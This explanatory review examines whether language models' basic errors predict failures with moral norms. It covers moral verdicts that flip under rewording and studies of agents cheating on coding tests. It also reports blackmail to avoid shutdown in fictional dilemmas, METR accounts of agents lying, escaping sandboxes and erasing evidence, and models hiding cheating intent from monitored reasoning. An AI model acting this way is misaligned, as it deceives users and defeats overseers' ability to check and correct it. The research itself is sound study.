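A consistent model's two figures should add up to about 100%. Disagreeing with both proposals makes sense if an act is permissible but not required, but human coders found this view in only one of 198 responses.

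The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, whether or not the wording included "not". Elkins and Chun suspect that the models react to words such as "rob" and overlook "not". A general lean towards "disagree", like the lean towards "no", would produce the same figures. Neither explanation fits the small models' answers to a military dilemma, in which they always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation, but the two answers are consistent with each other.

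The human coders also found that many models had not endorsed what their answers implied. Elkins and Chun's scoring counts disagreement with "should not rob" as support for robbery. Of 102 responses counted as support, 39 did not support the act, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed it. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving any reasons, so some apparently picked the wrong word and then argued against the act. Software that read only the first word would still act on that mistake.

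Larger models also made serious errors. In the robbery case, the US commercial models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he should not. Elkins and Chun scored each model by how much its apparent support for an act varied across four wordings, from 0 (no variation) to 1 (a complete reversal). GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash varied least, at 0.18. GPT-5.2 scored 0.37 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, so newer models were not always steadier. Two of the four wordings also mentioned the goal of the act, so the wordings differed by more than the word "not".

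None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests also measure models' opinions about what someone else should do, and Elkins and Chun caution that they did not test whether models obey prohibitions.

### Are people any steadier?

People are inconsistent too. Survey researchers have known for decades that question wording and the order of options affect people's answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people may reverse a choice when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. A model that changes some verdicts in response to surface details is therefore not necessarily worse than the person it might replace.

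The best evidence that models are worse than people comes from Cheung and colleagues, who gave both the same dilemmas and found the lean towards "no" only in models. Saim and Jiang also say that people do not share the models' response to emotion, but they asked only four people to rate 100 situations. Their average rating rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's shifts were no larger, although negative emotions lowered its ratings. The four people also rated all three versions of each situation, so they may have noticed the repetition and tried to be consistent. A better test would show each version to different people.

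Even if surface details changed a model's moral judgments as often as they change a typical person's, those changes could do more harm, because a widely used model repeats the same bias with every user.

### Do size, reasoning or training help?

Larger models are usually less affected by surface details, but not always. Saim and Jiang found smaller shifts in larger models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for general biases in judgment and reports that larger size reduced these biases by up to 39.5%. Shaw and colleagues found only a weak relationship between size and distractibility, and some larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones. Large commercial models also differ from small open ones in their training, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size.

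Reasoning often helps, but it rarely removes the problem. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero in Huang's tests and cut GPT-5.6 Luna's lean towards affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. With reasoning, Grok 4.1's score on Elkins and Chun's measure fell from 0.47 to 0.20. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four reasoning models still flipped 17% to 23% of verdicts, and reasoning did little to protect Qwen3 4B from distractors. In one case, Qwen reasoned that an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. It was predicting what the user would do instead of judging what the user should do. Carlini suspected a similar mistake in the chess model, which may have imitated weak players.

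Asking for reasoning does not guarantee it either. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced none on 99% of Huang's questions.

Training can make models steadier or less steady. According to the news site PsyPost, Cheung and colleagues found the leans towards inaction and towards "no" in the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the version trained only to predict text. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) audited 23 models on the same 14 dilemmas and found that small open models were about twice as unstable as commercial ones. Elkins and Chun credit the commercial developers' investment in alignment, which they did not measure. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details does not reliably help. When Shaw and colleagues tried it, two of the models became more sensitive to those details.

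### Why these errors differ from miscounted letters

When a model changes its moral verdict after a story about a foul smell, it has all the relevant facts both times but gives weight to a detail that should have none. Telling relevant details from irrelevant ones is a large part of judging what a norm requires. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" is a different kind of failure, because the model's input gives it poor access to the letters.

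Code cannot fix these errors the way it can fix a letter count. Users can instead ask a question in two opposite ways and distrust the answers if they conflict. This exposes judgments that change with the wording, but it will not catch a judgment that is wrong both times.

When reasonable people disagree about who was at fault, either verdict may be defensible, and a flip mainly shows that the model has no settled view. Llama's errors about leaving the victim of a hit-and-run are more troubling, because doing so is indefensible. Huang found that the effect of wording largely disappeared on dilemmas where a model had a firm view. If that holds more widely, the people most at risk are those who ask for advice because they cannot decide themselves.

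## Why do models break norms they can state?

A language model learns what norms require mainly from the text it is first trained on, and developers then train it separately to act on them. That later training often fails to carry over to situations unlike those it covered. A model can therefore state a rule correctly and still break it, much as the patient EVR reasoned well about social problems but behaved badly. In experiments from 2026, models broke an explicit rule most often when the information they had suggested the result would be accepted, which is a different fault from making an illegal chess move by accident. But one leading model kept the rule in every trial.

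### Knowing and caring

The worry that a machine might know what people want and not act on it is older than language models. In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized it as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering the suggestion that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also understand "be friendly", so people would only have to say it. Bensinger replied that programmers must give a system its goal before it can understand them, and that it will still pursue the goal they wrote after it becomes clever enough to see what they meant. They could tell it to adopt human values once it understands them, but they would have to program that instruction too, which would require some definition of human values.

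Language models reverse this order. They absorb a great deal about human values while learning to predict text, before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values was good news for alignment. Someone may fail to do what you intend because your instructions don't capture your intentions, or because they don't want to obey. According to Barnett, MIRI's writers had expected both problems to be hard. Nate Soares, for example, had called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. GPT-4 usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, so Barnett thought the problem of capturing intentions was on its way to being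 solved.

Barnett claimed that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's, something nobody had known how to write into a program. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. MIRI's side replied that understanding had never been the obstacle. Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course work out human values by reading Wikipedia and watching humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

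Understanding should come more easily to a model than good aims. False beliefs about people make a model worse at predicting their words, so training corrects them. Bad aims may not make its predictions any worse, so nothing corrects them unless developers set out to do so.

Later evidence supports Barnett on everyday cases. The models that Strimling and colleagues tested predicted Americans' judgments of etiquette better than almost any individual American did. But using a model to measure what is valuable would require more than good average accuracy. A powerful system that needed the model's approval could search for a description of its plan that the model would approve, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story can be enough to change a model's verdict.

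The reply also has a weakness, because "caring" is hard to test. One reader of Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Norm-following is easier to test, because researchers can state a rule, give the model an incentive to break it, and count how often it does.

### Cheating against a stated rule

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to write code that passes a set of tests might add a line that detects the test and prints the expected answer.

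METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found such cases in its own evaluations by scanning the reasoning that models write before they answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, on the grounds that the models knew users did not want it and cheated anyway. That rules out simple ignorance of what the user wants. The models may still have been confused about priorities, though, because an instruction to pass the tests can seem to permit cheating if it doesn't say how to pass them.

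In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) removed most of this ambiguity by stating the rule. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or write code that recognized particular test inputs, and said they could instead write "ABORT" and explain the problem. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, only 4 of 60 cheated.

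Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the example, because a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may have tempted its teammates as well. Later experiments avoided this by planting the cheats in the file:

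| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | With one | With three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even without an example to copy, Luna cheated far more often here than when it worked alone. The likely cause is a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they received that sentence. When agents in teams had an empty file and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

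Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission. They copied the same cheat less often when its label was less favourable, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Some also cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The other explanation is that the file shows agents a method they might not have found, since every honest solution failed. This must explain some of the copying, because many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

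If these agents took acceptance as permission, they don't quite fit the description "knows but doesn't care". A driver who sees everyone speeding past a police car still knows the limit, but may conclude that nobody enforces it and change their mind about what it requires in practice. The agents had much less excuse, because their instructions described the forbidden conduct and the label came from an automatic check, not from whoever wrote the rule. Some of the failure may therefore come from misjudging which signals have authority, and judging that is as much a part of understanding a norm as of following it.

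Misunderstanding cannot fully explain why models break norms they can state. When a note beside the accepted code said the test was known to be faulty, GPT-4.1's copying fell from 86% to 44%, but Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. A teammate's warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule worked well when the cheat had no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating, but 82% still cheated when the system had accepted the cheat.

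Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, so a language model can resist this temptation. This does not show that Anthropic has solved the problem, because Vaid tested only one of its models. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

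That study also pointed out that a model may copy few cheats because it has trouble making them work. A weak model can therefore seem to follow the rule, then start breaking it as it becomes more capable. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern Marcus has in mind, in which failures at simple tasks are a sign that a model will also fail to follow rules.

Models do similar things in real work, not just in artificial programming puzzles with a faulty test. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what users had allowed, in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR's examples include breaking out of sandboxes, getting round safeguards, lying to users and erasing evidence. Outside artificial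 scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

This pattern looks more like excessive attachment to completing the task than general indifference to norms. It also fits a complaint from one of Marcus's commenters that training makes models good at whatever earns a reward. The incidents came from published documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests, so they show what agents do under pressure but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

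### Refusing a request and judging it wrong

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusing a harmful request and judging it to be wrong are largely separate inside some small open models. A refusal therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is acting on a judgment that the request is wrong.

The study compared two directions in each model's internal activity just before it replies. One distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it accepts. The other distinguishes moral approval from disapproval.

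| Model | Similarity of the two directions (1 = identical) | Level that 95% of unrelated pairs stay below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The levels in the last column are high because the models' activity at this point varies in only about 8 to 15 independent ways, so even unrelated directions often overlap a little. The result for Qwen is weaker than the others because its similarity is not far below the level for unrelated pairs, and because the finding depends on how the researcher scales the activity.

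Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values for OLMo and Llama as active separation. The figures show only that the test found no link, because unrelated directions would quite often be this dissimilar by chance.

Separate directions can also depend on the same information. Llama has the lowest similarity of the three, yet further tests suggest that its refusals draw on broad moral content. OLMo's refusals seem to depend mainly on a narrower signal that a request is harmful, and much of the information behind its moral judgments does not affect whether it refuses. So at least one model's refusals do not simply follow from its moral judgments.

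If larger models resemble OLMo, this could help explain why the GPT models in the study Lazar describes so often refused to help people get around absurd rules. A model that refuses whenever it detects signs of wrongdoing would refuse these requests, even if it would call the rules absurd when asked. Nobody has tested this explanation on the GPT models.

OLMo's developers have released copies of the model from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when each direction appeared. After the first 1,000 steps of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, its moral directions already had a similarity of 0.87 to their form at the end of pretraining. The refusal direction came almost entirely from later training, and its closest forerunner in the earlier model had a similarity to it of only about 0.16. In OLMo, moral understanding came first, and refusal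 developed later without drawing on much of it.

### What carries over from training

Anthropic has studied how to make the connection stronger. In 2025, its researchers put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 did this and which kinds of training prevented it.

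They blame a gap in the training. Nearly all the material that taught Claude 4 to avoid harm consisted of conversations, but the dilemmas required it to use software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved machines. In one dilemma about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model's good conduct evidently depended partly on the character it was playing and partly on being in a conversation.

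Kutasov and colleagues then gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often they misbehaved in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
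| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation made surprisingly little difference. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice in the last row worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI had no tools to misuse. Learning to explain to people why they should not cheat or evade oversight apparently made the model less likely to do either itself.

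Training on these conversations helped little unless Claude had first revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. The quality of the reasons seems to matter more than whose dilemma they concern.

One result suggests that Claude 4 had not fully understood what it ought to do in these cases. Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model, a network trained to score how good answers are, to select the examples of resisting temptation. This worked even worse than choosing examples in which the AI simply behaved well. They believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in this setting. The blackmail may therefore have come partly from bad judgment, and a model that condemns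 blackmail in conversation may still misjudge a case that comes up partway through a task.

Anthropic's constitution also lets researchers compare the values a model can recite with how it acts. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the constitution's content better from documents about it than from questions and answers. Training on a large set of such documents, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a big improvement, but a model that still blackmails someone in almost a fifth of runs has not absorbed the constitution as its developers hoped. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize the constitution without internalizing it, so quizzing a model on its values is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

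### Are norms learned as one thing or many?

There is evidence both that models learn all norms as a single thing, such as being a decent character, and that they learn each norm separately. In the first case, training on any norm should affect the rest, while in the second, developers would have to teach honesty in conversation, in programming and in sales as different lessons.

Some of the evidence that models don't store each norm separately comes from training that goes wrong. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can leave it broadly misaligned, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Vaid also cites a study by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. If models stored every norm separately, learning to cheat on those tasks should have made them worse only at similar ones.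 *Teaching Claude Why* reports a more encouraging example, in which training a model on ethical advice for other people improved the model's own behavior.

Other results look more as if models learned many separate lessons. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations similar to the test dilemmas reduced misconduct in those dilemmas but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

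Misconduct in the dilemmas fell substantially when the researchers added tool descriptions to existing training conversations, even though the tools couldn't help with the user's request. Models apparently learn when a norm applies partly from features that have nothing to do with it, just as irrelevant wording affects their moral verdicts.

In December, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results with ethical advice don't contradict this, because they were the best of many attempts and Lindsey was describing what often happens.

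One way to reconcile the evidence is to suppose that training carries over widely when it changes the model's picture of its own character or its reasons for acting, and narrowly when it only attaches a response to a type of situation. The effects of renaming the AI and of giving reasons both fit this. It would also explain how narrow training in cheating can do broad damage, if the model learns from it that it is the sort of character that cheats. But this is still a hypothesis. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments used two older models and fictional dilemmas, and METR puts little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assesses real risks.

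Even on the hopeful view, developers cannot assume that a model will follow a norm in new settings just because it did so in tests. Good test behaviour is especially weak evidence when the tests resemble the training material.

### Slips and dispositions

A model that breaks a norm may have made a random mistake that it would not repeat, or it may be disposed to break the norm whenever circumstances are similar. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper listed on Anthropic's alignment blog, splits a model's errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part to study whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by behaving incoherently.

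The split is easy to work out for a simple rule. Suppose a model faces the same situation many times and breaks the rule with probability p. If a breach counts as 1 and compliance as 0, then

average error = p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term, p², is the consistent part, which statisticians call squared bias. The second, p(1 − p), is the inconsistent part, or variance. Each part's figure for a whole test is its average over all the situations.

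Suppose two models face ten situations, many times each. One breaks the rule 20% of the time in every situation. The other always breaks it in two situations and never in the other eight.

| | Overall rate of breaches | Consistent part | Inconsistent part | Breaches if 11 runs vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks the rule at random | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Always breaks it in two situations | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 20% |

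A test that ran each situation once could not distinguish these models, but they need different remedies. Running the first model 11 times and taking the majority decision removes nearly all its breaches, provided that the runs err independently. Voting does not reduce the second model's breaches, and anyone who learned which two situations cause them could exploit the model every time.

The same arithmetic helps to interpret Vaid's results. Luna cheated 96% of the time after seeing one accepted cheat. At least 96% of that error must be consistent, no matter how the cheats were spread over the problems, so random slips cannot be the main explanation. The 4 cheats among 60 agents working alone are harder to interpret. There were 20 problems and apparently three agents on each, so Luna may have slipped at random four times, or it may have a consistent tendency to cheat on one problem and have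 slipped once on another.

Researchers cannot tell why a model breaks a rule just from how consistently it does so. A model that always miscounts the letters in "seventeen" need not be disposed to deceive anyone. To distinguish a disposition to cheat from steady incompetence, researchers also need to change what the model stands to gain. If a model is merely bad at a task, it should do no better or worse when the system's labels change. Luna's conduct depended heavily on whether the system had accepted the cheat, as one would expect if it was breaking the rule to get its work accepted.

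The disposition was also temporary. None of the models' connection strengths changed during Vaid's experiments, so whatever made agents cheat came from the text in front of them. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents kept the rule.

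Asking whether a model is honest may therefore be misleading, because the answer can depend on the situation. Luna was mostly honest when alone but mostly dishonest beside a successful cheat. People also behave worse around people who behave badly, but few would go from keeping a rule more than nine times in ten when alone to breaking it more than nine times in ten after seeing one colleague get away with it.

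A model's written reasoning can offer another clue to whether a breach was a slip or deliberate, because only a deliberate breach involves a plan. But this clue is not always available. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalized models whose reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Repeating a situation while changing what a breach would gain avoids this problem, because researchers only need to observe what the model does. But they must make sure the model cannot tell it is being tested.

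## Do basic failures predict norm failures across models?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether language models that fail at basic tasks, such as counting letters, are also worse at understanding or following norms. In the closest available evidence, models that do well on general benchmarks also tend to do well on some tests of moral knowledge, so a model that fails at many basic tasks probably knows less about norms too. But more capable models do not reliably behave better, and on some tests they behave worse.

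### What a direct test would need

The claim that basic failures predict norm failures is a statistical claim about many models. A single model that miscounts letters and also lies to users does not support it, because all models might have both faults. To test the claim, a researcher would have to score many models on handling letters, tracking a changing situation, judging what norms require, and following norms when breaking them would bring a reward. If the claim is true, models that score low on the first two will tend to score low on the other two.

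The researcher would also need to measure general capability, because some models are simply worse at everything. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would still go together among equally capable models. If letter counting and judging norms correlate at r<sub>xy</sub>, and they correlate with general capability at r<sub>xz</sub> and r<sub>yz</sub>, the partial correlation is

(r<sub>xy</sub> − r<sub>xz</sub>r<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>yz</sub>²))

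Suppose, with invented numbers, that general capability correlates at 0.7 with letter counting and at 0.8 with judging norms. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.56 between letter counting and judging norms. If the observed correlation is 0.56, the partial correlation, which holds capability fixed, is zero. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.33, so miscounting modestly predicts worse norm judgment even among equally capable models. Someone who knows only that a model miscounts letters can reasonably use the raw correlation, but someone who already knows how capable the model is needs the partial one.

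Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came closest to such a test. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. But they had no letter-counting task and did not hold general capability fixed. They tried two basic tests, bAbI, which asks simple questions about short stories, and Dyck, which asks for the brackets that complete a sequence, but dropped both because the scores depended too much on the format of the answers. For example, the instructions for bAbI asked for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a route with two steps, such as "west north". A model that obeyed the instruction got these questions wrong, so the zeros that 47 models scored on all 52 partly reflect following instructions rather than failing to find a route.

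### One factor behind most scores

A model that does well on one ordinary benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Researchers often summarize such correlations by finding the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this combination captured about half the variation. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it captured 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% on typical batteries of tests for people. Other studies have found three factors instead of one, which the *ADELE technical blog* attributes mainly to changing sets of models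 and narrow benchmarks.

This is the best statistical support for inferring one failure from another. If a single ability lay behind everything models do, a model's failure at letter tasks would be evidence that it would also be bad at following norms.

However, some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, and one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Among models of the same period, one score may predict another less well. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the main combination of scores captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, though that is too few models to establish a decline.

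Scores could also rise together without any shared ability. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers have to improve each ability separately and work on them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern it calls "Claudiness". Claude models are unusually good at agentic tasks for their overall level but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

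In a contingent world, a model's weakness at a skill few customers pay for could tell us nothing about its other skills. Letter counting may be such a skill, since a little practice made the model Olmo 3 much better at spelling but did not improve its mathematics or science.

State tracking may be more closely tied to general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a model opens boxes to find hidden objects and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. Results on the three tests correlated positively with general benchmarks but also reflected abilities that those benchmarks miss. A model that keeps reopening empty boxes is therefore somewhat more likely to be weak in general, though the study did not test norms. One attempt is also not enough to judge a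 model. On an easy version with pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much safety benchmarks measure general capability. The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks, then correlated these scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

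Two later studies looked at how models act. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and measured capability with two knowledge tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models use dangerous capabilities, and compared the results with ratings based on users' votes. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better.

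| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with general capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS (Ren and colleagues) | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI (Ren and colleagues) | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (Ren and colleagues) | Is less inclined to repeat the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| Blackmail and leaking, 21 models (Wang and colleagues) | Avoids both | −0.44 |
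| Blackmail and leaking, 40 models (Wang and colleagues) | Avoids both | −0.16 |
| *PropensityBench* | Avoids using dangerous capabilities | 0.10 |

The correlation for ETHICS is about as high as that between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The correlations for conduct range from clearly negative to slightly positive. If miscounting letters is a sign of a weak model, a model that miscounts them tends to know less about ethics but, on Ren and colleagues' figures, also to flatter its users less.

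Desai and colleagues confirmed the result for moral knowledge with newer models. A single underlying ability explained models' answers to an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it explained their answers to two capability benchmarks. But the result does not hold for every test of moral judgment. Scores on *MOREBENCH*, which compares models' analyses of moral cases with philosophers' checklists, correlated with popular capability benchmarks at between −0.12 and 0.43. This may be because the comparison covered only leading reasoning models, which differ less in capability than Ren and colleagues' models did. The checklists may also be a noisy measure, as Zhu and Lazar's criticisms suggest.

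Weak models can also look well behaved because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, one of the tests Wang and colleagues used, gives models harmful tasks and counts failed attempts as safe. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score, 0.89. Yet it was barely better than chance at telling unsafe records of agents' behaviour from harmless ones, and it labelled 96% of the harmless ones unsafe. It may have earned its safety score by refusing the harmful tasks or by trying them and failing.

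Wang and colleagues also tested whether models that are better at recognizing unsafe behaviour behave more safely themselves, controlling for capability. The partial correlation between how well models told unsafe records from harmless ones and how well they avoided blackmail and leaks was 0.04. It rose to 0.37 when they counted only how well models recognized harmless records. With 20 models, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so a useful link remains possible.

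A model's developer predicted its conduct better than its capability did. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' rankings on blackmail and leaking, and more than half on resisting jailbreaks. Each developer contributed only a few models, so these shares are uncertain. But they fit the evidence that models learn what norms require mostly from ordinary text and learn to act on them mostly from later training, which differs between developers.

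### Why related models count for less

Models in the same family share much of their training data and methods, so if one is bad at letter tasks and at keeping secrets, the others probably are too. Treating 50 models from ten families as 50 independent pieces of evidence would therefore make a coincidence in one family look like a pattern.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined several tasks in one prompt and measured how far accuracy dropped on each. The drops correlated at only 0.24 between models in general, but at 0.56 between models with the same training recipe, such as Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The low general correlation is a reason not to assume that other models share ChatGPT's weaknesses.

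Family resemblance reduces how much a sample can reveal. Suppose there are n models in families of m, and that siblings' scores correlate at a on one test and b on the other. If the two tests are otherwise unrelated, the sample is worth roughly this many independent models:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

Fifty models in ten families of five, with sibling correlations of 0.8 on both tests, are equivalent to about 14 independent models. Researchers can account for this by sampling whole families instead of single models when they estimate uncertainty, as Desai and colleagues did with 31 families.

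Small samples can mislead even when they include no related models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless records and refraining from harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a similar problem with 13 models. Eight measures of the models' language together accounted for 84% of the variation in how advanced their moral reasoning was, but with so many measures and so few models, the result was not statistically significant.

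Someone who collects a few striking mistakes from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok has an even smaller sample.

### What a single failure is worth

Until someone runs the direct test, we can at least make the assumptions behind an inference explicit by using a likelihood ratio, which is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a certain model cannot grasp norms, or odds of 3 to 7. You also think that 90% of models that cannot grasp norms miscount letters, and that 80% of the others do too. If the model miscounts letters, the odds become 3 × 90 to 7 × 80, a probability of about 33%. Now suppose that 70% of models that cannot grasp norms reverse clear moral verdicts when someone rewords a case in irrelevant ways, but only 10% of the others do. Starting again from 30%, if the model reverses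 its verdicts in this way, the odds become 3 × 70 to 7 × 10, a probability of 75%.

| Observation | Probability if the model cannot grasp norms | Probability if it can | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscounts letters | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 33% |
| Counts letters correctly | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Reverses its verdicts | 70% | 10% | 7 | 75% |
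| Keeps its verdicts | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 13% |

Most models miscount whether or not they grasp norms, so a miscount hardly changes the estimate, however silly it looks. Counting correctly is more informative here because few models manage it.

The ratio can change as models improve. If only 30% of models that cannot grasp norms and 10% of those that can still miscounted letters, a miscount would raise the estimated probability that a model cannot grasp norms from 30% to 56%. The miscount would then be a sign of an old or weak model, such as the one behind ChatGPT's voice mode. If you already knew which model it was, you would learn much less from the miscount.

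Ten mistakes with the same cause are little more evidence than one. If a model miscounts ten words, for example, tokenization may have contributed to all ten mistakes. Multiplying the ratio again for each mistake would raise the estimate to 58% with the original numbers, but this assumes that the mistakes are independent. A miscounted word, an illegal chess move and a reversed verdict would together be better evidence than ten miscounted words, unless all three had the same cause.

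### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people informally revise their expectations of a model after seeing one of its answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and tracking objects.

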